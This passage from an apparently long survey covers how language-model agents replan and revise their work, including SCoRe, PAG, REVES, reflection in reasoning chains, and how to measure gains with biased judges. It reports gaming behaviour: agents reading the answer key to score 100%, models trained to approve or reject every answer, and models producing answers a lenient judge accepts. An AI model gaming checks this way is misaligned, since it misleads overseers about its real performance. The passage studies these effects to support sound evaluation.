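Ahmadnia and Caragea compared the method with a version that writes its list once and works through it in order. They used seven models and three tasks: murder mysteries with clues scattered through a long story, questions that require combining several facts, and a letter puzzle.

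In the letter puzzle, the model joins the second-to-last letters of four words. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven models and three prompt styles.

| Task | Questions per path, fixed list | Questions per path, replanned | Accuracy, fixed list | Accuracy, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 9.1 | 9.5 | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Combining facts | 3.0 | 7.2 | 69.8% | 71.6% |
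| Letter puzzle | 3.9 | 7.3 | 43.3% | 51.2% |

Replanning helped on average in all three tasks, but it also led the models to ask more questions. On the mysteries, where the two versions asked about the same number of questions, the gain was under one point. The large gain on the letter puzzle came with nearly twice as many questions, each of which also added a prediction to the vote. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.3 questions per path on the puzzle with fixed lists and 6.9 with replanning, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 41.2% with a prompt to plan before solving. The benefit may therefore come from asking enough questions rather than from revising which ones to ask.

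Ahmadnia and Caragea also counted how often replanning changed the next question. On the mysteries, all seven models changed the planned question more than 90% of the time at every step. On the letter puzzle, models often settled into working word by word, and Phi-4 changed its next question only 5% to 8% of the time between the second and fifth questions. Yet with the plan-first prompt, replanning raised Phi-4's accuracy on the puzzle from 40.8% to 61.2% and lowered it on the mysteries from 78.0% to 75.2%. Frequent changes to a plan evidently don't show that the changes are useful, especially if rewording counts as a change.

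A third version wrote one question at a time, with no list. It used the full ten questions per path but often repeated questions, despite an instruction not to. On the letter puzzle, only 6.6 of its ten questions were distinct, and its accuracy averaged 46.0%. ReHoPER avoids repeats because a rule in the software skips any question the model has already answered.

Extra sampling alone does not explain ReHoPER's advantage on the puzzle. Phi-4 scored 10.8% with a vote over 181 independent answers and 59.3% with ReHoPER, which was also faster. Llama 3.1 70B scored 35.1% with voting and 79.3% with ReHoPER, although ReHoPER took about a quarter longer. Breaking the problem into small questions clearly helped these models. With five rounds of revision, Self-Refine solved 10.0% of the puzzles with Phi-4 and 28.0% with Llama 70B, but it used far fewer model calls.

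Voting over all predictions also contributed, with an average accuracy of 64.6% across the models, prompts and three tasks, compared with 55.5% for a single path's last prediction.

### How often an agent should replan

An agent in a changing environment can replan after every action, at intervals, or never. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat this as a trade-off. The benefit of a new plan is the expected improvement over keeping the old one:

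benefit = E[V(situation, new plan) − V(situation, old plan)]

where V is the future reward the agent can expect. Replanning is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost in tokens, delay and instability. They describe the cost of instability as

k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.8, replanning at every step costs 0.2k and replanning at every fourth step costs 0.05k. With poorer plans, at Q = 0.4, replanning at every step costs 0.6k. The formula is a way to think about the problem, and Paglieri and colleagues did not measure its terms directly.

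Replanning tends to help more as a plan gets older. A detailed list of moves goes out of date quickly, while a general aim such as "find food before nightfall" can remain useful after many unexpected events. Plans also stay useful for longer in a stable environment.

They tested the idea in Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements. Llama 3.3 70B played 100 games per condition, choosing each action after reading a text description of its surroundings.

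| Llama 3.3 70B plans | Score (maximum 1) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and scored lower. Unlike in most experiments with working agents, every condition in this one had environment feedback, because even the agent that never planned saw the result of each action. The difference between never planning and planning every four steps therefore reflects what written plans add to the same kind of feedback. Planning every four steps scored 0.036 higher, or less than one achievement per game, and used about 20 times as many tokens.

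Even that small gain may not come from better reasoning. The prompt held at most 16 past observations, so a written plan could also have preserved information that had dropped out of the history. A short written summary without a plan would be a useful control.

Results from a second environment suggest why constant replanning hurts. The agent had to reach a target in a network of points while seeing only the nearby ones. Agents that planned at every step returned most often to the point they had just left, and they reached the target less often than agents that planned at intermediate frequencies. Each new plan could send the agent in a different direction before the previous one had time to work. Agents that never planned also backtracked often.

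Paglieri and colleagues describe a consistent trend across models and tasks in which agents do best when they plan at an intermediate "Goldilocks" frequency. Their further results are more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B got steadily worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network task when it planned rarely or not at all. It scored poorly in Crafter when it planned constantly, partly because it confused the markers for a plan with those for its built-in reasoning. The best frequency seems to depend on the model and the task, and in some cases not planning at all works best.

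Two earlier results also favor reflecting less often. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, agents did slightly better when they reflected only on low-scoring steps than when they reflected at every step. Sun and colleagues found that most models chose worse next actions after reviewing their own choices.

Models did not reliably judge when to replan. When told to plan only when necessary, models in the Crafter study tended to plan either at every step or never. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose when to plan scored 0.387 with 1,714 tokens, slightly above the best result of the untrained 70B model. In one game it dropped its current aim when food ran low, found something to eat, and then made a new plan to craft better tools. When a separate experiment penalised the trained agents for every planning token, they planned less and their scores hardly changed, so written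 plans may matter less once an agent has learned the game well.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In one task from the web-agent study, the agent had to find deals for the Great Escape amusement park. It tried to select the park from a menu and received a message that the selection had failed. It clicked the menu and tried again, failed again, and tried a third time. Across the GPT-5 nano runs, 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page, and 10.4% of failures involved more than three repetitions of the same action.

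Timing may be part of the difficulty. Probe-and-Resume, a test from October 2026, found that critics were little better than chance at judging half-finished work and more useful at the end. Unfinished work is hard to judge because a missing step may be a mistake or may come later. This problem arises in every round for DS-STAR's critic, though a wrong verdict of "insufficient" often adds only one step.

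An earlier wrong answer can also make it harder for an agent to correct itself. A November 2026 study of search agents showed a model its own wrong answer again. A confident earlier answer lowered one model's score by 16.1 points, even with the evidence in view. This resembles the anchoring that Verma found in coding models, which copied their failed programs. Gathering more evidence would not solve this problem if the agent kept defending its first conclusion.

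### Separating new evidence from better reasoning

An experiment can separate these effects by recording the tool results from the first attempt and controlling which second attempts receive them. Suppose an agent has failed 100 tasks, and each second attempt has the same token budget. The numbers below are invented.

| What the second attempt receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 20 |
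| The task and the recorded tool results | 42 |
| The task, the old plan and a critique | 18 |
| The task, the old plan, a critique and the tool results | 45 |

Of the 45 tasks solved with replanning, 20 would have been solved by trying again, and the tool results account for another 22. The old plan and critique add only three when the tool results are present, and do slight harm when they are absent. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 45 would appear to come from replanning. An experiment with only the first and last conditions would show a gain of 25, but could not separate the effect of the tool results from that of the old plan and critique.

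This design may be unfair to the agent. Deciding to check whether a region records its sales in cents takes some insight, and a fresh attempt that receives the result doesn't have to think of the query. A further condition can let the fresh attempt choose its own queries, up to the same number. If it rarely runs the useful one, then the first attempt helped by revealing what to look for. That is a real advantage of replanning, even though the answer came from the data.

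Withholding feedback from one part of a system at a time can also show which part benefits from it. Nam and colleagues hid the program's output from DS-STAR's critic but not from its planner. Further experiments could hide it from both, and then from the planner alone. Replacing the output with results from another task tests whether its content matters, but misleading results can hurt performance more than having no results. The test therefore also needs a comparison with a blank result, as the *REFLEX* experiment with mismatched images showed.

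Live websites make these tests harder, because prices change and a submitted form can't be taken back. Researchers can save a copy of the environment when the agent fails and start each condition from that copy. One group of agents continues with the old plan, another writes a new plan using the history, and a third receives only the current page and the task. If the first group does as well as the second, the apparent gain from replanning came from another chance at execution. If the third does better than the second, the history is hurting performance, and the best way to replan may be to keep the evidence and delete the old plan.

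## Models trained to revise their own work

Most of the loops described so far used models not specifically trained to revise. Such training, which can use the answer key, can help a model correct more of its wrong answers and change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

### An answer key in training but not in use

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt against an answer key, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A company could train the retail agent this way on thousands of old sales questions with known answers. The agent might learn to look for cancelled orders before it adds up revenue. When the manager asks a new question, the agent would still look for cancelled orders, but it would have no correct answer to compare its report with.

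Corrections under these conditions can meet the working definition, because neither the agent nor the stopping rule uses the key during the run. The test questions must stay out of the training data, though, or the weights could store their answers. Training also tends to improve first answers, so a fair test compares the trained model's revisions with its own fresh attempts, not with the untrained model's answers.

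### SCoRe and the problem of trivial edits

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, now a baseline for later methods, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model makes two attempts at each problem. Between them, it receives an instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. The wording is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong.

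They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. One version, STaR, used runs in which Gemini 1.5 Flash had corrected itself. Another, Pair-SFT, paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The table shows results on 500 maths problems kept out of training. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
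|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR, plus examples of right answers staying right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples of right answers staying right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Fine-tuning mostly taught the model not to change its answers. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made trivial edits or none. The training examples also contained the untrained model's mistakes, which differed from the ones the trained model made. During training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

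Ordinary reinforcement learning ran into a similar problem. A model can earn full reward by improving its second attempt, but also by getting the first one right and repeating it. Training drifted towards repetition. SCoRe counters this in two stages:

1. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises any drift of first attempts away from those of the untrained model. The model can therefore gain reward only by improving its second attempt.
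2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

With α = 2, for example, a repair earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer loses 1. Because a repair earns more than two right answers, training could in principle favour worse first attempts. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, so there is little sign that this happened.

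In one published example of a repair, the task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first attempt, the model multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and correctly gets 3.

SCoRe's revisions corrected wrong answers on 29 of the 500 problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 7. Kumar and colleagues report that revision lowered the base model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised SCoRe's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, although SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to correct. A model trained only to give one good answer reached 61.8% in a single attempt, 2.6 points below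 SCoRe's second attempt.

SCoRe did better than voting alone when both had 32 solutions per problem. Revising each of 16 solutions once and then voting raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for a vote over 32 fresh solutions. The comparison doesn't count the extra input the model processes when it revises, but the result still differs from those for small models not trained to revise, whose self-criticism did worse than voting.

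### PAG revises only after finding a fault

In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the same model solves a problem, checks its solution step by step, and labels the answer correct or wrong. It writes a new solution only if it labeled the answer wrong. Most of the experiments allowed two solutions per problem.

Training uses the answer key to score both the solutions and the verdicts. Jiang and colleagues had to keep these rewards separate. When a later solution's reward also counted towards the verdict before it, the model learned to reject every answer, because each rejection gave it another chance to earn a reward. When only the last output earned a reward, the model learned to approve every answer. When a revision was required every time, the model soon stopped changing its answers, which was SCoRe's original problem.

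| Model and test | Ordinary reinforcement learning, one answer | PAG, first answer | PAG, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 61.6% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 32.4% | 35.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 79.5% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.2% | 16.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Minerva Math | 36.5% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

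Revision added between 0.2 and 3.7 points, but the critic improved far more. The share of wrong answers that the 1.5B model rejected rose from 4.4% to 65.8%, and the share of right answers it accepted rose from 52.9% to 91.2%. Some of this gain may come from learning the format. The untrained model rejected few wrong answers but also accepted only about half of the right ones, which suggests that many of its verdicts were missing or malformed. In the published examples, the model checks its answer mostly by solving the problem again, so it may find errors more by noticing that two attempts disagree than by inspecting the first.

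Jiang and colleagues also compared revision with parallel sampling on MATH-500, using the 1.5B model. They sampled K solutions, had the model correct each one once, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over unrevised solutions. Eight revised samples outperformed 32 unrevised ones, which the paper describes as a fourfold gain in efficiency.

The fourfold figure leaves out the checks. With revision, the model produced eight first solutions, eight checks and at most eight new solutions, for up to 24 calls. Without revision, it produced 32 solutions if the label counts solutions, or 64 if the label follows the paper's definition of parallel sampling as 2K solutions. At the published detection rates, the model would reject about 30% of its first answers, so revision would average about 18 calls. If checks are about as long as solutions, sampling without revision would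 use roughly 1.7 times as much compute with 32 solutions, or 3.5 times as much with 64.

That is still a good result for revision, but voting improves slowly once it has many samples, so a small lead in accuracy can look like a large saving. The experiment also didn't test replacing each rejected answer with a fresh attempt. Even without revision, choosing the sample that the trained critic rated most likely to be correct beat a majority vote by about one point on MATH-500, so some of revision's advantage may come from better filtering.

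### REVES trains on wrong attempts

Suppose a model gets a problem wrong twice and then right. Standard training on whole runs gives all three answers the same credit, including the two wrong ones. *REVES* instead treats the wrong answers as starting points for practice:

1. The current model revises its answers to each training problem for up to eight rounds. The method keeps only runs that begin with a wrong answer and end with a right one.
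2. Each intermediate answer becomes two exercises. One asks the model to correct the answer, with a notice that it is incorrect, and the other asks it to judge whether the answer is correct.
3. The model trains on these exercises and the original problems with ordinary one-answer reinforcement learning. The next cycle collects new mistakes from the updated model.

Collecting mistakes only once worked much worse, because the model stopped making those mistakes and had little left to learn from them.

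When no checker is available, REVES uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. A confidence score c measures how strongly the model favoured particular tokens near the end of its answer. From the third round on, the loop stops at round t if

c_t / (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_t) > 0.5

As printed, the stopping rule requires the newest answer to score higher than all earlier answers combined. If the rule is never met, the method returns the most confident answer. Meeting it should be rare if the scores are similar, yet runs on MATH-500 stopped after an average of 4.5 rounds out of a possible 16, so the software may use a different rule.

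The table separates results with and without a checker for Qwen2.5-7B. "RL" is ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer.

| Test and training | One answer | Up to 4, own confidence | Up to 4, answer key | Up to 32, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, RL | 17.9% | 18.7% | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| AIME 2024, REVES | 14.9% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 45.7% |
| AIME 2025, RL | 10.4% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 22.9% |
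| AIME 2025, REVES | 9.3% | 15.1% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| MATH-500, RL | 76.1% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| MATH-500, REVES | 76.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% | 94.7% |

REVES leads by up to 17.6 points with the answer key, but without it the lead shrinks to 0.9 and 2.6 points on the two AIME sets, and REVES falls behind on MATH-500. This may be because the model was trained to correct answers already known to be wrong, while about three-quarters of its first answers on MATH-500 are right. A larger budget and a stricter threshold raised its MATH-500 score to 81.6%, using nearly nine rounds per problem. The study does not compare this with a vote over nine answers generated from scratch.

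Another experiment on AIME 2025 shows that the model needs to learn both correction and judgement. When trained only on correction exercises, it scored 16.5% with the answer key and 8.3% without it. When trained on both types of exercise, it scored 21.2% with the key and 15.8% without it.

The programming experiments all used a checker. After each failed program, the model received feedback from the problem's public tests. The loop stopped once a program passed them, and hidden tests then helped determine the score. With up to 32 attempts on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, REVES solved 29.5%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The study also tested fresh attempts, using best-of-N.

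| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Revision | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| Standard multi-round training | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| PAG | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| REVES | 29.5% | 29.3% |

REVES made revision much better, but only enough to match fresh attempts. The other three models did better with fresh attempts than with revision, even when they had test results to guide their revisions.

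### Reflection inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can revise their work without an external loop. In their long chains of thought, they often give an answer, write something like "Wait", and then keep working. This looks like self-correction, and several studies have counted how often the answer improves.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and mostly fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage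 points.

These percentages make correction look rarer than it is. Most first answers needed no correction, and a chain that corrects itself once and then confirms the new answer five times counts as one correction in six reflections. In an experiment that gives a better sense of scale, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The net gain from continuing was therefore about a fifth of the answers that were wrong at that point, although some of the difference may come from stopping in the wrong place. The study also counts any correction made before the first complete answer as part of the first try.

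Their training experiments are harder to reconcile with learned self-correction. Reinforcement learning raised one 7B model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1 points. For a 32B model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on more chains with successful corrections did not raise the repair rate, which stayed between 4% and 6% whether none or all of the examples were such chains. This matches SCoRe's results with imitation.

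*FoE* (2026) also found that reflection removes very few of the errors in a chain. After the first solution, reflections became less frequent and shallower, and some only reworded the faulty logic. More encouragingly, *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted a single error in arithmetic and algebra solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model sometimes identified the exact step. But the model's task was to find an error, and it had not made that error itself.

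d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in over a million chains, mostly from small models during training. Only 6.3% contained one. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model was right in 14% of chains with a change and 33% of those without. Harder problems probably prompt more changes, and the gap shrank to about 8 points after a statistical adjustment for the problem. Even then, a chain that is already going badly may be more likely to change course, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing course did harm.

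Asking the model to reconsider and think step by step in a second pass had a better result, raising accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro take the larger number of corrections as evidence that the model was not changing answers at random. However, it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. It corrected 23% of the wrong answers and got 23% of the right ones wrong on the second pass, and at those rates a second pass would not improve the accuracy of a model that was already right half the time. The request to think step by step might also have raised accuracy if it had been in the first prompt.

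Reflection is more selective in *REIN* (2026), which also lets the model decline to answer. The model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). Like SCoRe, it improved mainly because it rarely made a right answer wrong, though it left most errors uncorrected.

### New tasks and more rounds

Learned revision carries over to new problems of a similar kind. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python tasks, then tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the tests. Revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the model without this training gained only 3.0 points. A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as the SCoRe model did but lost 1.8 points when it revised its own, so skill at fixing another model's errors evidently doesn't guarantee self-correction.

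Evidence for transfer to tasks unlike the training tasks is weaker. REVES, trained only on maths and code, also improved on small sudoku puzzles and on placing chess queens so that none attacks another. A checker stopped those runs, so they do not show that the model could recognise a correct solution by itself. PAG's revisions helped on AIME problems but hardly at all on Minerva Math, although both are mathematics. All three methods also need training problems whose answers a program can check, which are scarce for open-ended work such as planning a report.

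Later rounds of revision bring smaller gains. Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe for a single revision and warned that further ones might be less effective. PAG models trained with two solutions per problem kept improving when allowed up to eight, but most of the gain came from the first revision. Training with four solutions instead of two raised the score at the eighth solution by one point. Models trained with REVES on runs of up to eight rounds kept improving up to 32 rounds, but the test used gold labels to decide when to stop.

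The same limit affects long chains of thought. In 2025, *e3* found that most existing reasoning models did not keep improving on hard problems beyond the token budget used in training. One way to help them do so was to train them to combine operations such as generating, checking and refining. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training budget "compute extrapolation" and argues that AI companies began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. It is probably easier in fields such as mathematics, where a model can recognise partial progress. Outsiders rarely know how much computation a model used per task in training, so they can't easily tell whether a long series of revisions exceeds that amount.

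## Measuring gains without an answer key

An evaluation can use an answer key, as training can, provided the key isn't used during the run. Researchers with a benchmark can hide the correct answers until the agent has finished, so measuring the gain from replanning is mostly a matter of careful record-keeping. A company whose agent answers new questions every day has no correct answers, so it has to estimate the gain, and most of the available signals tend to overstate it.

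### Scoring every version after the run

When labels exist, the procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, fix the number of rounds, or the rule by which the agent itself decides to stop.
2. Store the answers where the agent cannot reach them.
3. Save every version of the plan, with its critique and its result.
4. After the last run has ended, score all the versions, including the first.
5. Count the repairs and regressions, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.

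Fixing the number of rounds in advance matters because accuracy can rise and fall from one round to the next. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% on a set of competition problems with two rounds of revision, 35.0% with three, 42.5% with four and 40.0% with five. An experimenter who chose the number of rounds after seeing these scores would report 45.0%, but users could not count on getting that accuracy.

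Leaving the answers out of the prompt doesn't hide them if agents can find them in their environment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes optimisation loops in which agents read the answer key this way. The reported scores were 100% on all six test suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean baselines.

The usual test for step 5 is the exact McNemar test, which looks only at the tasks whose result changed. If revision made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression. With eight repairs and one regression, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 20/512, or 3.9%. Comparing the two overall percentages without accounting for the fact that they come from the same tasks would often miss a difference of this size.

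### The crash-data study

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported their results in this form in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*. Their agent, much like the hypothetical retail agent, turns a question about road accidents into a database query, runs it on 4.4 million Wisconsin crash records, and explains the result. They tested it on 300 questions with reference queries that analysts had reviewed. The agent never saw the reference results.

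Without a critic, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answered 242 questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues then added a critic that read the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. If the critic rejected the query, the model wrote a new one, for up to three rounds.

| Set-up | Repairs | Regressions | Accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 80.7% | – |
| Fixed rules as critic | 1 | 0 | 81.0% | 1 |
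| Model as critic | 2 | 2 | 80.7% | 1 |
| Model and rules as critic, vote over five queries | 6 | 23 | 75.0% | 0.002 |
| Model as critic, with the database's definitions | 8 | 1 | 83.0% | 0.039 |
| The same, with query results and other evidence added to the feedback | 10 | 1 | 83.7% | 0.012 |

The full table for the critic with definitions accounts for all 300 questions:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
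|---|---|---|
| Right before | 241 | 1 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 50 |

The voting set-up repaired more answers than the plain critic but made 23 correct answers wrong. It added both voting and rules, so the counts don't show which of them caused the new errors. Scoring the query that won the vote before any revision would separate their effects.

The definitions barely improved the critic's ability to spot errors. When Zhu and colleagues replayed the critic on 55 wrong queries that had run without an error, it rejected 22 without the definitions and 24 with them. Yet repairs rose from two to eight, so the definitions seem to have helped mainly by making the critiques more useful. The agent had answered questions about motorcycles using other columns, such as one for bicycles, and the revised queries used the right one.

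The gain is tentative for several reasons. Zhu and colleagues designed the two successful set-ups after studying the agent's failures on the same 300 questions, and they call for confirmation on new ones. None of the three set-ups they registered in advance produced a significant improvement. The critic was also given definitions of related columns that the planner may not have had, and the study doesn't compare the loop with fresh attempts at equal cost. The loop fixed none of the wrong answers to questions that compare two groups or periods, where the agent had scored only 43.3%. The retail manager's question about two quarters is of this kind.

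### What the substitutes for labels miss

A company without labels might start with executable checks, which are cheap and objective. These checks catch queries that fail with an error, which are certainly wrong, but 55 of the 58 wrong answers in the crash-data study came from queries that ran. One question asked for pedestrian accidents in each season, and the agent's query returned twelve monthly counts without raising an error. Rules about the shape of a result can also flag correct answers. For example, a rule might flag an empty table, which is sometimes the right answer.

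Agreement among runs is another possible signal. If eight independent attempts return the same region, that answer is more likely to be right than if they return four different ones. But runs of the same model can share a mistake, and variety grows more slowly than the number of samples. *Refining Over Resampling* grouped attempts at AIME 2024 problems by the similarity of their reasoning and found about 1.2 groups among two attempts and about 2.5 among 32. Revision can also raise agreement without raising accuracy if each new plan copies the one before it.

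A model can state its confidence as a number, but that number is still the model's own judgement. It helps only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and checking that requires labels. The related confidence score in *REVES* was a poor replacement for the answer key.

The critic's verdict is the easiest signal to inflate, though also the most tempting to use because the loop already produces it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them without running them. For a single program, the model's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. When the model's verdict determined which of the 16 programs to keep, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. A loop that revises a plan until the critic approves it selects for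 approval in a similar way, so a high approval rate is almost guaranteed.

### Judges and their own output

A separate judge, a model that grades the finished plans but takes no part in the loop, avoids the most direct form of this problem. The choice of judge matters because models tend to be lenient towards their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this leniency in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They compared how often twelve judges wrongly passed their own failed outputs and those of unrelated models.

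The size of the effect varied widely. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own. It judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, but its errors were concentrated in its own work. On instructions like the one about commas, most judges slightly favoured their own output, but the difference was statistically clear for only two of them. Using a panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

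Raw scores can hide this preference. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Terra, a GPT model that was a strict judge in general, gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

Some of this apparent self-preference may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer, because a model that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to recognise a wrong solution from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. The cause makes little difference for measuring replanning, because a judge that favours its own style and one that lacks the knowledge to see the fault will both pass too many of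 the plans that the same model got wrong.

Using several judges is only a partial remedy. Zhou trained a model on grade-school maths problems to give answers it would itself accept, then showed its wrong answers to judges from three model families. All three accepted 55% of them. Making a judge write down its own answer before it used the one under review worked much better. The judge then accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the answer.

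That method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that software can compare. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. In the revenue task, a judge could work out the region from the orders file before reading the agent's report. If it also counted the cancelled orders, it would confirm the wrong region.

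### Correcting a judge with a small labelled sample

A biased judge can still be useful if its error rates are known. Suppose people label a sample of plans, and the judge accepts a share TPR of the right ones and a share FPR of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate over all plans is then

acceptance = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

and solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

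This is the Rogan–Gladen formula of 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the classic estimator of how common a condition is when the test for it makes errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning that TPR exceeds FPR.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones. If revision raises the judge's acceptance rate from 70% to 82%, accuracy has risen from 55% to 76%. The acceptance rates overstate both accuracies and understate the gain.

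This calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on first drafts and revised plans. Revision may break that assumption, since it tends to remove the faults that a model notices and leave the ones it doesn't. If the FPR on revised plans is 0.60, an acceptance rate of 82% corresponds to an accuracy of 63%, and the gain shrinks from 21 points to 8. At an FPR of about 0.66, there is no gain.

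Shifts of this size do occur. In Zhou's training experiment, the judge's FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and its acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. With the original error rates, the formula would give a final accuracy of about 92%. Training against a judge is a stronger pressure than a few rounds of revision, but on Blocksworld, GPT-4 also accepted wrong plans at a much higher rate when they came from the end of its own revision loop than when they came from an ordinary sample.

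The judge therefore needs to be recalibrated on revised plans. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when the same judge error rates were used to correct both models' scores, the estimates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. The confidence intervals excluded the true value. Both judges were much worse at grading the better model's answers. A judge's error rates can also differ between first and revised plans, even though the same model wrote them all.

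This appears to conflict with *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the formula stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the test set differ. But that result covers differences in the share of right answers, and it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. A good revision loop raises the share of right plans, which the formula can handle, but it may also change the kind of wrong plans that remain, and the formula can't correct for the resulting change in the judge's error rates.

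### How many labels are enough

Small samples make the corrected figures very uncertain. In the example above, suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong plans from each version. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives roughly 55% ± 9 points before revision and 63% ± 13 points after it, even with an unlimited number of judged plans. The ranges overlap too much for these 400 labels to establish a gain of eight points. The second estimate is less certain because the judge is worse at telling right plans from wrong ones after revision, and the formula divides by the difference between the rates at which it accepts each.

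Labelling a random sample of 200 plans from each version and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about ±7 points. Using a mediocre judge can therefore make an estimate less precise than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

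Prediction-powered inference avoids having to choose between the labels and the judge. It starts from the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

accuracy = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance on all plans − acceptance in the labelled sample)

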